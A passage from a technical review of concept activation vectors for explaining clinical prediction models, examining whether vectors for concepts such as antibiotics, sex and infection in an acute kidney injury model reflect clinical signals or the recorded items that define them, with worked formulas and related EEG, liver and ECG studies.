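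Wenkmann and Garreau prove that a CAV's variance falls as 1/N, where $N$ is the size of the comparison group, but their proof treats the concept examples as fixed. That makes sense when photographs without stripes are plentiful and photographs with stripes are scarce. But the 65 patients who received an NSAID are a chance selection, so their average has its own error. In the formula, $2m/n$ becomes $m/n_C+m/N$, where $n_C$ is the size of the concept group. With 65 concept patients and an unlimited comparison group, the cosine rises from 0.20 to only 0.28 in the weakest case, and from 0.72 to 0.83 in the strongest. Matching patients one to one, as Mincu and colleagues did, prevents even this gain.

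Wenkmann and Garreau compared several ways of computing the vector on images, text and tables. In a test that used the sex column of an income dataset as the concept, the difference of averages gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time. They also found that stable vectors don't guarantee stable TCAV scores, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of an input's sensitivity when it is near zero. They therefore advise splitting the random examples into several sets and averaging the scores.

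Schnoor and colleagues disagree. They recommend using all the examples for a single CAV and estimating its covariance, which describes how much the vector would vary if the researcher drew the examples again. For each input $x_i$, the covariance gives a standard error $\tau_i$ for the sensitivity $S_i$. In place of a vote of 0 or 1, the input then contributes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

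A sensitivity of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04 would count as 0.69, which is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive under the method's assumptions. The ordinary score would count it as 1.

Their advice seems the better of the two for hospital concepts, because patients are scarce. Dividing 65 matched pairs into five sets of 13 would lower each vector's cosine from 0.72 to 0.42, even for a concept that separates well. The standard error also has to account for the correlation between hours from the same patient, or it will be too small.

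### Reasons for a failed classifier

A classifier close to 50% can have several causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The layer does not encode the concept | Train a classifier on the model's inputs. If it succeeds where the one on activations fails, the network has probably discarded the information |
| The layer encodes it along a curved boundary | Train a non-linear classifier on the same activations and the same split of patients |
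| Many patients are in the wrong group | Review charts, then rebuild the vector from confirmed cases |
| The window misses the concept | Measure accuracy hour by hour, before and after the event |
| There are too few cases | Train on 20, 40 and 60 patients per group and see whether accuracy is still rising |

As a useful addition to the last row, the researcher can cut the AKI groups down to the size of the failed concept's groups. If the AKI groups still separate, the method can find at least a strong concept with that many patients.

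Sex is a concept that clearly needs these checks. Mincu and colleagues tested CAVs for sex using three windows and three layers, and none was significant, with p-values for accuracy from 0.16 to 0.77. They suggest that the features related to AKI may not differ between the sexes, or that the model may not encode sex. They also warn that the patients may have been too varied or the windows badly chosen, and that a non-significant CAV does not prove that the model ignores sex.

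The geometry supports the warning. If the best possible classifier could identify a patient's sex 60% of the time, a vector from about 65 patients per group would score 52% on average. The first layer also scored 52% over the period from admission to AKI. The other eight results give little reason to think the activations contain information about sex, but the test was too weak to rule that out.

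Some of the explanations are less likely for sex than for infection. The record states each patient's sex, so few patients should be in the wrong group. Sex also does not begin partway through the stay, although its effects on the record might be clearer in some hours than in others. A shortage of cases is the easiest problem to fix. The rule limited the groups to patients who developed AKI, and the windows ended at the injury, when signs of failing kidneys may well outweigh everything else. Without the AKI requirement, almost all of the 47,296 patients could be used, including thousands of each sex.

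The model performed about equally well for women and men, with areas under the curve of 0.862 and 0.845. This doesn't settle the question either, because a model could achieve equal accuracy by inferring a patient's sex from creatinine and body weight and adjusting its risk estimate accordingly.

### Patients in the wrong group

For antibiotics, misplaced patients are a serious possibility. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) gives a standard description of two groups that contaminate each other. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the true distributions of patients with and without the concept, the researcher actually samples from

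$$\tilde P_+=(1-\kappa^+)P_++\kappa^+P_-,\qquad \tilde P_-=(1-\kappa^-)P_-+\kappa^-P_+$$

Here $\kappa^+$ is the share of the concept group that lacks the concept, and $\kappa^-$ is the share of the comparison group that has it. It follows that if a classifier has balanced accuracy $A$ on the true groups, its accuracy on the mixed ones is

$$\tilde A=\tfrac12+(1-\kappa^+-\kappa^-)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

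Suppose half of the antibiotic group has no infection, as the blood culture figures suggest, and 10% of the comparison group has one. The factor in brackets is then 0.4, and a classifier that recognises infection with 90% accuracy would score 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 66%. Mincu and colleagues measured a similar accuracy, 65%, in the second layer. Their result could equally come from a layer that encodes infection well and a rule that identifies it badly, or from accurate groups and a layer that hardly encodes infection, and only a chart review can distinguish these cases.

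Random contamination shortens the difference between the averages but leaves its direction unchanged. In this example, $d$ shrinks to 40% of its true value, so the researcher needs about six times as many patients for an equally good vector. Similarly, *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) explains that optimising a classifier for balanced error or the area under the curve gives the same result on contaminated groups as on clean ones, even if the contamination rates are unknown. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), balanced error is the only measure based on the two groups' error rates for which this always holds. Equal group sizes, as in the AKI study, therefore already help, because they make ordinary error equal to balanced error.

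The protection depends on the misplaced patients resembling the group they belong to. Patients who receive cefazolin before surgery have no infection, but they differ from other uninfected patients because they have all had an operation. Placing them in the infected group makes the vector partly represent surgery, and no choice of error measure removes that effect.

Other methods correct for the contamination explicitly. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) notes that these methods typically start by estimating the noise rates. For a hospital concept, the estimates would have to come from a chart review, and a small review gives imprecise estimates. A special case uses confirmed positive examples and unlabelled ones. This would suit a concept such as sepsis, where confirmed cases exist but a missing code is only weak evidence that a patient didn't have the condition.

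Changing the training objective can also help. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on bird photographs, adding more wrong labels where the human labellers had been less confident. A noise-tolerant objective raised the area under the curve for concepts from 0.876 to 0.913 in one type of network and from 0.831 to 0.846 in another. But these networks learn the concepts during training, so the gain may not carry over to a CAV fitted to a model that is already trained.

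### Curved boundaries

A network can encode a concept without placing all its examples on one side of a flat boundary. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses stripes as an example. A network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras has to separate the four animals, but it need not put the striped ones, tigers and zebras, on one side and lions and cows on the other. Sepsis could be similar, because septic patients may have either a fever or an abnormally low temperature. If a layer arranges patients by temperature, septic patients will be at both ends, with uninfected patients in between, and the averages of the two groups may coincide.

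Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region. They start from a function $K(a,a')$ that is large when two sets of activations are close together, and define the concept density at a point $a$ as

$$\rho(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(a,a_i^+)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(a,a_i^-)$$

The density is positive where examples with the concept are more common nearby than examples without it. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same $K$ sets the boundary of the region, because it has to store only some of the examples.

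*Concept Activation Regions* compared regions with vectors on handwritten digits, bird photographs and ECG recordings of single heartbeats. The ECG network separated normal from abnormal beats, and the concepts were four types of abnormal beat labelled by cardiologists. With 200 examples in each set, the regions classified new examples considerably better than the vectors did, especially in the later layers. Those layers have fewer activations, which makes flat boundaries harder to fit. The difference in layer size cannot explain the falling accuracy in the AKI model, because its three recurrent layers are all the same size.

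A region has no single direction, so neither the presence score nor conceptual sensitivity applies directly. Crabbé and van der Schaar report the TCAR score, the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the region. Across the ECG classes and concepts, this score correlated at 0.99 with the true share of examples that had the concept, compared with 0.74 for the TCAV score. The comparison favours regions because TCAR is designed to measure how often a concept is present, while TCAV measures how the output responds to it. The TCAR score for "infection" could therefore be 100% among patients with AKI even if the model makes no use of infection.

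A flexible boundary can also pick up more of the unintended differences between the groups, and it usually needs more patients. Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves used a flat boundary in their one example with patient records. The network predicted deaths from prostate cancer in a dataset of 171,942 men, and the concepts were the five grades doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread. With 250 patients in each set, the classifiers were 90–100% accurate. This was an easy case because doctors calculate the grade from two scores that the network received as inputs.

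### Graded concepts

Splitting patients into two groups discards information when the concept comes in degrees. A patient whose creatinine has risen to 1.9 times baseline is nearly at stage 2 AKI, while a patient still at baseline is healthy, yet a rule based on stage 2 may treat them alike. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) avoids the split by fitting a linear regression that predicts a measurement from the activations. The vector points in the direction in which the measurement increases.

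Their network detected breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. The concepts were measurements of cell nuclei, such as their area and the contrast of their texture, taken from 300 images in a separate dataset. As a check that a layer encodes a concept, they used $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. They then combined it with the average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the sensitivities:

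$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

If the average sensitivity is twice its standard deviation, $Br$ is 1.2 for a concept with an $R^2$ of 0.6 and 0.1 for one with an $R^2$ of 0.05. A poorly encoded concept thus gets a score near zero even if its sensitivities are consistent. (Graziani and colleagues finally divide all the scores by the largest absolute value.)

The $R^2$ for the Euler coefficient, one of the measurements, was unstable and averaged almost zero over repeated runs, so its vectors may have been random directions. The TCAV test still did not reject it, with a p-value of 0.01, whereas the p-value with $Br$ was 1.0. A weakly separated hospital concept could also pass the TCAV test when its vectors are random, and a score that includes the quality of the fit provides some protection against this error.

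In hospital records, creatinine relative to baseline could replace the AKI groups, and an organ failure score could replace a sepsis code. But the regression needs a measured value for every patient, and doctors order tests for the patients they are worried about. A regression on 200 activations can also fit any measurement perfectly in fewer than 200 patients, so the researcher has to calculate $R^2$ on patients left out of the regression.

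### Modelling the activations instead of the boundary

The pattern-CAV that Pahde and colleagues recommend reverses the usual calculation. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. A pattern-CAV comes from predicting each activation from the label $t$:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

With two groups, this points in the same direction as the difference of averages.

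For example, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two activations and leaves the second alone. Each activation has its own noise with a variance of 1. Severity of illness, which is unrelated to the concept, moves both activations together and adds a shared variance of 2. The pattern is (1, 0), which is the true effect of the concept. The best linear classifier uses the second activation to subtract some of the effect of severity from the first, so its weights are proportional to (0.6, −0.4), or (0.83, −0.55) at length one. If the predicted risk depends only on the second activation, with a gradient of (0, 1), the concept has no effect on the predicted risk. The pattern correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, while the classifier's weights give −0.55, which wrongly suggests that the concept lowers the risk.

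Pahde and colleagues found similar errors in a two-dimensional simulation, where the sensitivity computed from classifier weights depended on the direction of the unrelated variation. They then used artificial bird pictures in which only one part, such as the wing or beak, identified each class, so the networks had to rely on it. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, Pattern-CAVs gave the strongest possible TCAV scores for these parts, while vectors from classifier weights gave weaker ones. In the third network, ResNet18, every method did equally well.

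The drawback is that the groups separate less well, so Pahde and colleagues suggest using classifier weights to decide whether a concept is present in a particular example.

Mincu and colleagues use classifier weights throughout. For a concept such as antibiotics, with an accuracy of 61–65%, it would be safer to also calculate the sensitivity using the difference of averages. If the two vectors give sensitivities with opposite signs, the data do not support a claim about the direction of the concept's influence.

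## Clinical signal or detection of the defining item

A concept activation vector may not represent the condition it is named after, even if it is estimated from thousands of patients. A classifier that separates patients who received an antibiotic from those who did not may be detecting the effects of infection or the antibiotic entry itself, which is one of the model's inputs. High accuracy and a significant p-value are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires a test whose result depends on which one is correct.

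### Two readings of the same vector

A patient might develop pneumonia on Monday morning, receive the first dose of an antibiotic that evening, recover on Thursday and stay on the drug until Saturday. If the "antibiotics" vector is a feature detector, the patient's presence score should stay at its usual level until Monday evening and then jump. If the vector represents infection, the score should start to rise on Monday morning, with the fever and fast pulse, and turn negative around Thursday as the activations move back. A patient who receives cefazolin before a hip replacement should have a high score if the vector is a feature detector and an ordinary score if it represents infection.

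The vector probably mixes the clinical signal with detection of the defining item. To estimate the proportions, we need to know how many treated patients have an infection. Gupta, Millham and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Immunocompromised Patients Treated With IV Antibiotics*, reviewed the charts of 350 patients who had received intravenous antibiotics for possible sepsis in nine emergency departments. A bacterial infection was definite or probable in 49.5% of patients with weakened immune systems and 59.1% of the others. In intensive care, *Likelihood of infection in patients with presumed sepsis* found that as many as 43% of those treated for sepsis probably had no infection.

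Suppose, then, that infection affects 60% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones. (The 20% is a guess that allows for viral infections and untreated bacterial ones.) Suppose also that the drug entry and the infection shift a layer's activations by equal amounts at right angles to each other, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The difference between the group averages contains the drug's effect in full and the infection's effect with a weight of 0.6 − 0.2:

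$$v=u_{\text{drug}}+0.4\,u_{\text{infection}}$$

The cosines of this vector with the two effects are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.4^2}}\approx 0.93\quad\text{(drug)},\qquad \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1^2+0.4^2}}\approx 0.37\quad\text{(infection)}$$

A vector intended to represent infection would therefore point almost entirely along the drug entry. The presence scores would be misleading too:

| Change in the patient over the lag | Presence score |
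|---|---|
| Drug entry only, such as cefazolin before surgery | 0.93 |
| Infection and drug entry | 0.92 |
| Infection only, before the first dose | 0.37 |

The sensitivity would be positive whether the model's predicted risk rose with infection or only with the drug entry. It would be 0.19 if the gradient were 0.5 along the infection effect and zero along the drug effect, and 0.46 if the two gradients were swapped.

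A more accurate rule would only partly solve this problem. Even if all the treated patients and none of the untreated ones had an infection, the cosine with each effect would be 0.71, because the drug entry would still differ between the groups as much as the infection did.

Two of the assumptions may be too pessimistic. Infection changes many entries in the record, so its effect on the activations may be larger than the drug's. If it were 2.5 times as large, infection would contribute as much to the vector as the drug. The drug's effect may also have faded by the 24 hours before AKI, the period Mincu and colleagues used to train the classifier. If only a fifth of it remained, the vector's cosines would be 0.45 with the drug and 0.89 with infection. A researcher could measure the fading by adding an antibiotic entry to a record and tracking the activations hour by hour.

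The accuracies reported for the hospital concepts give some evidence of whether the classifiers detected the listed drugs themselves. The drug list defines the groups, so if a layer kept a clear, shared trace of those drugs, a classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly. The antibiotic classifiers were right only 61–65% of the time, so any such trace must have been weak. The 36 drugs might also leave 36 different traces, which a single direction would capture badly. For NSAIDs, accuracy was about 80% in the first layer, which is more consistent with a lasting trace of the drug.

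### The scores on hospital data

Mincu and colleagues conclude that their concepts capture correlated signals and "do not act as 'feature detectors'". They base this on presence scores and sensitivities for three concepts in test patients, and they chart the averages.

| Concept | Presence score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AKI | Higher at stage 2 than 48 hours earlier, and higher than in patients without AKI | Positive at every time examined |
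| NSAIDs | Slightly higher two hours before AKI than at the time of the drug; similar near AKI in patients who had no NSAID | Small at the time of AKI, with no clear pattern |
| Antibiotics | Higher at the time of AKI than at the time of the drug | Some influence on the predictions |

They also plot scores for individual patients. In one patient with AKI, the score for the AKI concept began to rise about 48 hours before stage 2. In one patient who received an NSAID, the score for that concept rose in all three layers after the drug. In two other NSAID patients, for whom the model predicted no AKI, the score did not rise or was negative. In a fourth NSAID patient, the score rose when the patient received the drug, just as the model raised a false alarm.

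The claim about feature detectors rests mainly on one patient who received an antibiotic. The presence score did not rise when the drug entry appeared but rose later, closer to the kidney injury.

### What the timing shows

This patient is evidence that the vector does not respond only to the antibiotic entry. The presence score compares each hour with the hour one day before, so a vector that responded only to the entry should have produced a jump in the score as soon as the entry appeared.

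However, the classifier had learned from the hours shortly before AKI, when many patients had been on antibiotics for some time. It may have learned to detect signs that appear later in treatment, such as repeated doses or blood tests for vancomycin levels. In that case, the vector would respond weakly to a first dose and more strongly as treatment continued, without representing infection.

The late rise also fits a vector that tracks the risk of AKI. The model predicts AKI within 48 hours, so its activations should change as the injury approaches, whatever the cause. The AKI concept behaves this way, and Mincu and colleagues note that its score seems to follow the predicted risk. In their example, the score starts to rise at about the time the training label switches from "no AKI within 48 hours" to "AKI within 48 hours".

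The NSAID results are harder to explain without this third reading. Patients who had never received an NSAID scored about as high near AKI as those who had, so the score at that point did not reflect the drug or any injury specific to it. The false alarm also fits this reading, because the score and the predicted risk rose together in a patient who did not develop AKI. But the rise came at the time of the NSAID, so a feature detector would produce it too.

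Patients in the comparison group also develop AKI, but the effect of the approaching injury cancels out only if the injury is equally severe and equally predictable in both groups. Suppose the approach of AKI shifts the activations five times as far as a drug entry does, and the shift is 20% larger in the antibiotic group because sepsis causes severe injuries. The vector then contains as much of the AKI direction as of the drug direction. With the infection term from the earlier example included, its cosine with the AKI direction is 0.68. A patient whose kidneys are failing after blood loss would score high for "antibiotics" without having an infection or receiving an antibiotic.

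The AKI concept is circular by design, so it cannot help decide whether a concept vector reflects a clinical signal or detects the defining item. Its positive sensitivity shows that the calculation works on real records, but any vector close to the model's own output would also have positive sensitivity.

A few individual patients are also weak evidence. The plots mark a band of one standard deviation around the scores from shuffled labels. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of vectors trained on shuffled labels lie above the band in any hour. Each patient is scored over many hours and at three layers, so some scores could exceed the band by chance. In some of the other patients who received antibiotics, the layers disagreed about whether the score rose.

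Two measurements would show how closely the antibiotics vector tracks AKI risk. One is its cosine similarity with the AKI vector in each layer, which Mincu and colleagues don't report. The other is the presence score in infected patients whose kidneys stayed healthy. If the score rises only in patients who go on to develop AKI, the antibiotics vector mostly reflects predicted risk.

### Comparison with occlusion and gradients

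Mincu and colleagues set the concept scores beside two rankings of individual entries. Occlusion computes

$$o_{i,t}=F_t(x)-F_t(x\mid x_{i,t}=b)$$

where $F_t(x)$ is the predicted risk at hour $t$ and $b$ is a replacement value for entry $i$. They set $b$ to zero, which means "absent" for an on/off entry and the population average for a measurement. The gradient ranking uses the absolute size of $\partial F_t/\partial x_{i,t}$. Both rankings cover only entries that are present in the hour in question.

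For the antibiotic patient, vancomycin was among the ten entries with the highest gradients in the same hour in which the presence score failed to rise. This seems to support the claim, though perhaps only weakly, since the output responded to the drug entry while the activations did not move towards the concept. A place in the top ten means little if the hour has only a few dozen entries, and the predicted risk was low then, so all the gradients were probably small. Occlusion, which is closer to removing the drug, ranked the presence of a urine output measurement first and had no antibiotic in its top ten.

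The claim is about how the vancomycin entry affects the concept score, and neither ranking measures that effect. The same occlusion formula would measure it if the presence score replaced the predicted risk.

Single entries had little effect on the predicted risk. The highest occlusion score in the rankings, averaged over patients and hours, was 0.019, so removing the top entry changed the predicted risk by about two percentage points. A condition spread over many entries could have a much larger effect, which a concept score can in principle measure.

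Mincu and colleagues add that a concept can help a doctor decide what to do. Creatinine and urea rank high, but they are signs of AKI and not its causes, so a doctor can't prevent the injury by treating them. "Dehydration" or "nephrotoxicity" would be more useful for choosing an action. That choice also depends on what the concept vector represents. High sensitivity to the antibiotics vector is a reason to treat the infection thoroughly if the vector represents infection, but a reason to stop or change the drug if it represents a drug that harms the kidneys.

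### Deleting the defining item

The most direct check is to remove the item and score the patient again. The researcher takes test patients who received a listed antibiotic and deletes every entry for those drugs, including any blood tests of their levels. The deletions must cover the whole history, because a recurrent network carries earlier entries forward. The researcher then runs the altered records through the model and compares how far the activations move along the CAV with and without the deleted entries.

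Distance along the CAV is better for this than the cosine, because deleting entries also changes the total length of the movement. In the worked example, a patient with an infection and a drug entry moves 0.93 + 0.37 = 1.30 units along the vector. Deleting the drug entry reduces this to 0.37, or 29% of the original movement. In the version where the drug's effect had faded to a fifth, the same deletion reduces the movement only from 0.98 to 0.89, so 91% remains. Deleting an equally common but unrelated item, such as a laxative, would show how much any deletion changes the score.

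Septic patients rarely go several days without antibiotics, so the model may respond unexpectedly to a record that shows this. The test is most convincing in the first hours of treatment, when the altered record still looks like the record of a patient whose doctor has not yet prescribed anything.

Deleting the drug entries from all records before computing the activations can also improve the vector, because the classifier then has to separate treated from untreated patients using the rest of the record. In the worked example, this removes the drug term and leaves only the infection term. If accuracy stays at 61–65%, the original separation did not depend on the drug entries.

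This works fully only if, among patients with the same infection status, receiving the drug is unrelated to the rest of the record. In that case, the best way to predict who received an antibiotic is to identify who is infected. Surgical patients who receive cefazolin break this condition. The classifier would learn to recognise them by their anaesthetics and wound care, so the new vector would partly represent surgery.

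### Patients with only the item or only the condition

Researchers can run a similar test on unaltered records by looking for patients in whom the drug, the infection and the kidney injury do not occur together. The table gives the expected change in the presence score under each of the three readings.

| Patient | Drug entry | Infection | AKI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cefazolin before surgery, healthy kidneys | Rise | No change | No change |
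| Infection before the first dose, healthy kidneys | No change | Rise | Small rise |
| AKI after blood loss, no infection or antibiotic | No change | No change | Rise |

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) applied the second row's logic to a widely used sepsis prediction model from Epic, a company that sells health record software. The model's inputs included antibiotics. Across 77,582 hospital stays, its area under the curve was 0.87 when they used all predictions up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

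Some of this fall occurs because less information is available early in a stay, not because the model detects orders. Kamran and colleagues therefore trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's fall came from relying on what staff did. A test of a CAV needs a similar comparison, or the researcher may mistake the effect of having less early data for evidence that the CAV detects the defining item.

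A model's accuracy need not depend on treatment having started. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82–0.92 overall and 0.81–0.92 for predictions made before the first antibiotic order.

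The definition of sepsis behind this result required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an infected patient who went untreated counted as not having sepsis. The choice of definition can change the answer. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, restricting predictions to the time before orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics slightly lowered the area under the curve for one definition but not for two others. To test an antibiotics vector, a researcher needs evidence of infection that does not depend on antibiotics, which usually means a chart review.

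Finding treated patients without an infection is easier. Of the patients with normal immune systems whom Gupta and colleagues reviewed, 23.2% almost certainly had no bacterial infection, and another 17.7% probably had none. The usual alternative diagnoses were excess fluid or heart disease, too little fluid, and flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Several of these conditions can harm the kidneys, so a high score in such a patient could still reflect AKI risk. Patients who received cefazolin before a planned operation and recovered normally would make a cleaner test.

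### Rebuilding the concept from a second proxy

If a vector represents infection, a different way of identifying infected patients should produce a similar vector. The second method could use a positive blood culture, or a fever together with a high white cell count.

The similarity may be smaller than one would expect. Suppose that each proxy has its own effect on the activations, at right angles to the other's, and that both vectors contain infection with a weight of 0.4. Their cosine is

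$$\frac{0.4\times0.4}{1+0.4^2}\approx 0.14$$

A cosine of 0.14 is only about twice the typical size for two random directions in a layer of 200 units. Estimation error lowers it further. If each estimated vector has a cosine of 0.6 with its true direction, the expected cosine between the two estimates is 0.14 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.05, which is indistinguishable from chance. A low cosine between two proxies therefore proves little unless the researcher first deletes both defining items from the records.

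A high cosine can also mislead. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the non-concept examples. Two vectors built with the same comparison patients share the chance peculiarities of those patients. If each vector is the difference between two group averages, and the groups are of equal size, this alone gives vectors built from randomly chosen "concept" patients a cosine of about 0.5. Each proxy should therefore have its own comparison patients.

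The chest X-ray experiment in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* shows how noise can hide agreement between vectors. Individual vectors for atelectasis from the two datasets had a cosine of only 0.10, compared with 0.41 after averaging. Random vectors gave about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so even 0.10 was above chance. But in both datasets, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists tend to mention atelectasis in certain kinds of patients, both vectors could contain the same error. A second proxy is therefore most useful when its errors have different causes from the first proxy's errors.

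Testing whether the classifier transfers may be easier. A researcher could train it on antibiotics and apply it to patients with positive and negative blood cultures who have not yet received an antibiotic. Accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that the vector contains something related to infection, even if the two vectors have a low cosine similarity.

### A classifier on the record itself

A layer's activations contain no information that was not in the inputs, so classifiers trained directly on the record can reveal where the separation comes from. The researcher summarises each patient's entries up to the end of the window and uses everything except the listed drugs to separate the two groups. (The drugs alone would separate them perfectly, because they define the groups.)

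If a classifier trained on the record's other entries is about 65% accurate, the drug entries are not needed to explain the antibiotic classifiers' 61–65%. If it is only 52% accurate and a classifier trained on a layer's activations reaches 65%, the layer must be using the drug entries. This second conclusion holds only if the classifier trained on the record is flexible enough, because the network may combine entries in ways that a linear classifier cannot. With 70,770 possible entries and a few hundred patients, the researcher would also have to limit the number of entries or train on a much larger group.

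The entries a classifier relies on without the defining drugs also help to name the concept. Infection is a plausible name if they are temperature, white cell count and culture results, but another name would be more accurate if they are anaesthetics or the number of blood tests. This doesn't establish which entries the CAV itself uses, so the deletion test is still necessary.

### Concepts from several sources in EEG research

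Brenner and colleagues went further in drawing examples of a concept from different sources, using electroencephalograms (EEGs). They built the concept of spikes and sharp waves, which can be signs of epilepsy, once from a public collection of recordings at Temple University Hospital and again from 45 patients at their own hospital in Aachen. Specialists had marked the events in both sets. The TCAV scores for "abnormal" were significant in all four layers tested, whichever hospital the examples came from. Eye movements and other ordinary activity mostly had no significant effect.

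They also defined frequency bands in two ways, by filtering real recordings and by generating artificial waves. With both methods, only the slow waves, in the delta and theta bands, had significant scores. The artificial waves are especially useful here because they have no features of particular patients, hospitals or recording equipment that a classifier could learn to recognise instead of the frequency.

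The agreement was less complete when Brenner and colleagues contrasted the concepts with one another instead of with random recordings. Theta waves remained significant, but delta waves did not, and faster waves scored high in some layers. With the Aachen examples, eye movement became significant in three of the four layers.

Vectors with similar scores can also point in different directions. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a sensitivity of 1, although they are at right angles. Brenner and colleagues compared patterns of scores across layers but did not report cosines between the vectors from different sources, so their two spike concepts could represent partly different things.

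In *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) chose concepts that they expected to give positive, negative and null results. Their network used EEGs to classify real and imagined fist movements as left or right, with a balanced accuracy of 83%. They first used recordings of these movements as concepts. As expected, the "left fist" concept had a positive effect on the prediction of a left fist movement, and the "right fist" concept had a negative effect. Like the test with the AKI concept, this checks little more than the calculation.

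Their other concepts came from brain activity recorded in people at rest. They estimated which brain area each four-second stretch of activity came from and grouped the stretches by the area where alpha waves departed most from their usual level. The right side of the brain controls the left hand, and the concept for the right motor area had a significant positive effect on "left fist" in all five layers tested. The concept for the left motor area had a negative effect or none, and the concepts for the left and right primary visual areas had no effect.

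Nobody in these recordings was performing the task, so the vector could not simply detect fist movements. The null result for the visual area also makes it less likely that any alpha-wave concept would have scored high. One weakness is that Madsen and colleagues had already adjusted the concepts to the pattern they later found in the network, because they chose their method of assigning activity to brain areas by checking which of several best showed the difference between left and right in the movement recordings.

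Madsen and colleagues also tested marked events in a seizure-detection network, using 60-second windows. Brenner and colleagues object that such events are often short, so a long window may contain several kinds of event. Their own windows cover only the marked activity, although different events can still overlap. Hospital records have the same problem over longer periods, because the 24 hours before AKI can include an operation, a new drug and an infection.

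A hospital version of the fist experiment would need concepts whose direction of effect is known. Recovering kidney function should lower the predicted risk of AKI, and a recorded item with no plausible link to the kidneys should leave it unchanged. If the unrelated item also raised it, the result for antibiotics would mean much less.

### Concepts that are thresholds on an input

Some concepts differ little from the recorded item that defines them. *Surv-TCAV* (Pastore, 2025) adapts TCAV to a model that predicts survival in primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease, from 17 variables in 276 patients. The model consists of decision trees and has no layers of activations, so Pastore fits the direction in the space of the numerical input variables. A tree model's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Pastore therefore estimates a smoothed gradient by averaging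 over 80 small random shifts.

The table gives the change in predicted log survival time along each direction, in standard deviations of the predictions.

| Concept | Definition | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholestasis | Bilirubin and alkaline phosphatase both in the top quarter | −0.247 (−0.591 to 0.085) |
| Coagulopathy | Prothrombin time in the top quarter | −0.060 (−0.135 to 0.024) |
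| Low albumin | Albumin in the bottom quarter | −0.172 (−0.304 to −0.031) |
| Older age | Age in the top quarter | −0.184 (−0.315 to −0.053) |
| Clinical complications | Any of three physical signs, such as swelling | −0.122 (−0.189 to −0.058) |

If a classifier can use the albumin value, it can identify low albumin from that value alone, so its direction should lie close to the albumin axis. The vector is then a feature detector by construction. This is harmless because "low albumin" describes only the recorded value, but the result adds little to an ordinary plot of predicted survival against albumin. The single test result used to define "coagulopathy" is not enough to establish a disorder of blood clotting, which is what the term means.

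"Clinical complications" is the only one of the five concepts whose vector cannot be detecting the items that define it. Pastore codes the defining physical signs as categories, and the direction uses only numerical variables, so the classifier has to identify these patients by their age and laboratory results. This has the same effect as deleting the defining items before training.

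## Whether the measured influence is stable and real

Suppose a vector has passed the tests for detecting the defining item and plausibly represents infection. The user still wants to know whether infection affects the model's predictions. Three claims are easily confused here. *Encoding* means a classifier can recover infection from a layer's activations. *Sensitivity* means the predicted risk changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. A *causal effect* means the predicted risk would be different if the same patient had no infection.

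A network can encode a concept, be sensitive to its vector, or depend on the concept itself, and each can occur without the others. It may encode a patient's sex and never use it. It may be sensitive to a "green" vector but ignore colour, as in the images of coloured bars. When the predicted risk is near 0 or 1, sensitivity to an infection vector may be tiny even though removing the infection would change the prediction a lot. The results for the AKI model concern encoding and sensitivity in a single trained network. An August 2026 study of heart recordings examined whether such sensitivities persist when the examples change and when the network changes.

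### Day-long heart recordings

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm. They used 84 continuous ECG recordings, each about a day long, cut into ten-second windows. The network had an area under the curve of 0.976 on patients left out of training.

The three concepts come from the beat and rhythm annotations supplied with the recordings. "Irregular timing" is the variation in the spacing between heartbeats, and "ectopic beats" is the share of beats that are abnormal. The third is how close a window is to a switch between rhythms. The paper calls it both "proximity" and "distance", so it is unclear whether a positive sign refers to being closer to a switch or farther from one.

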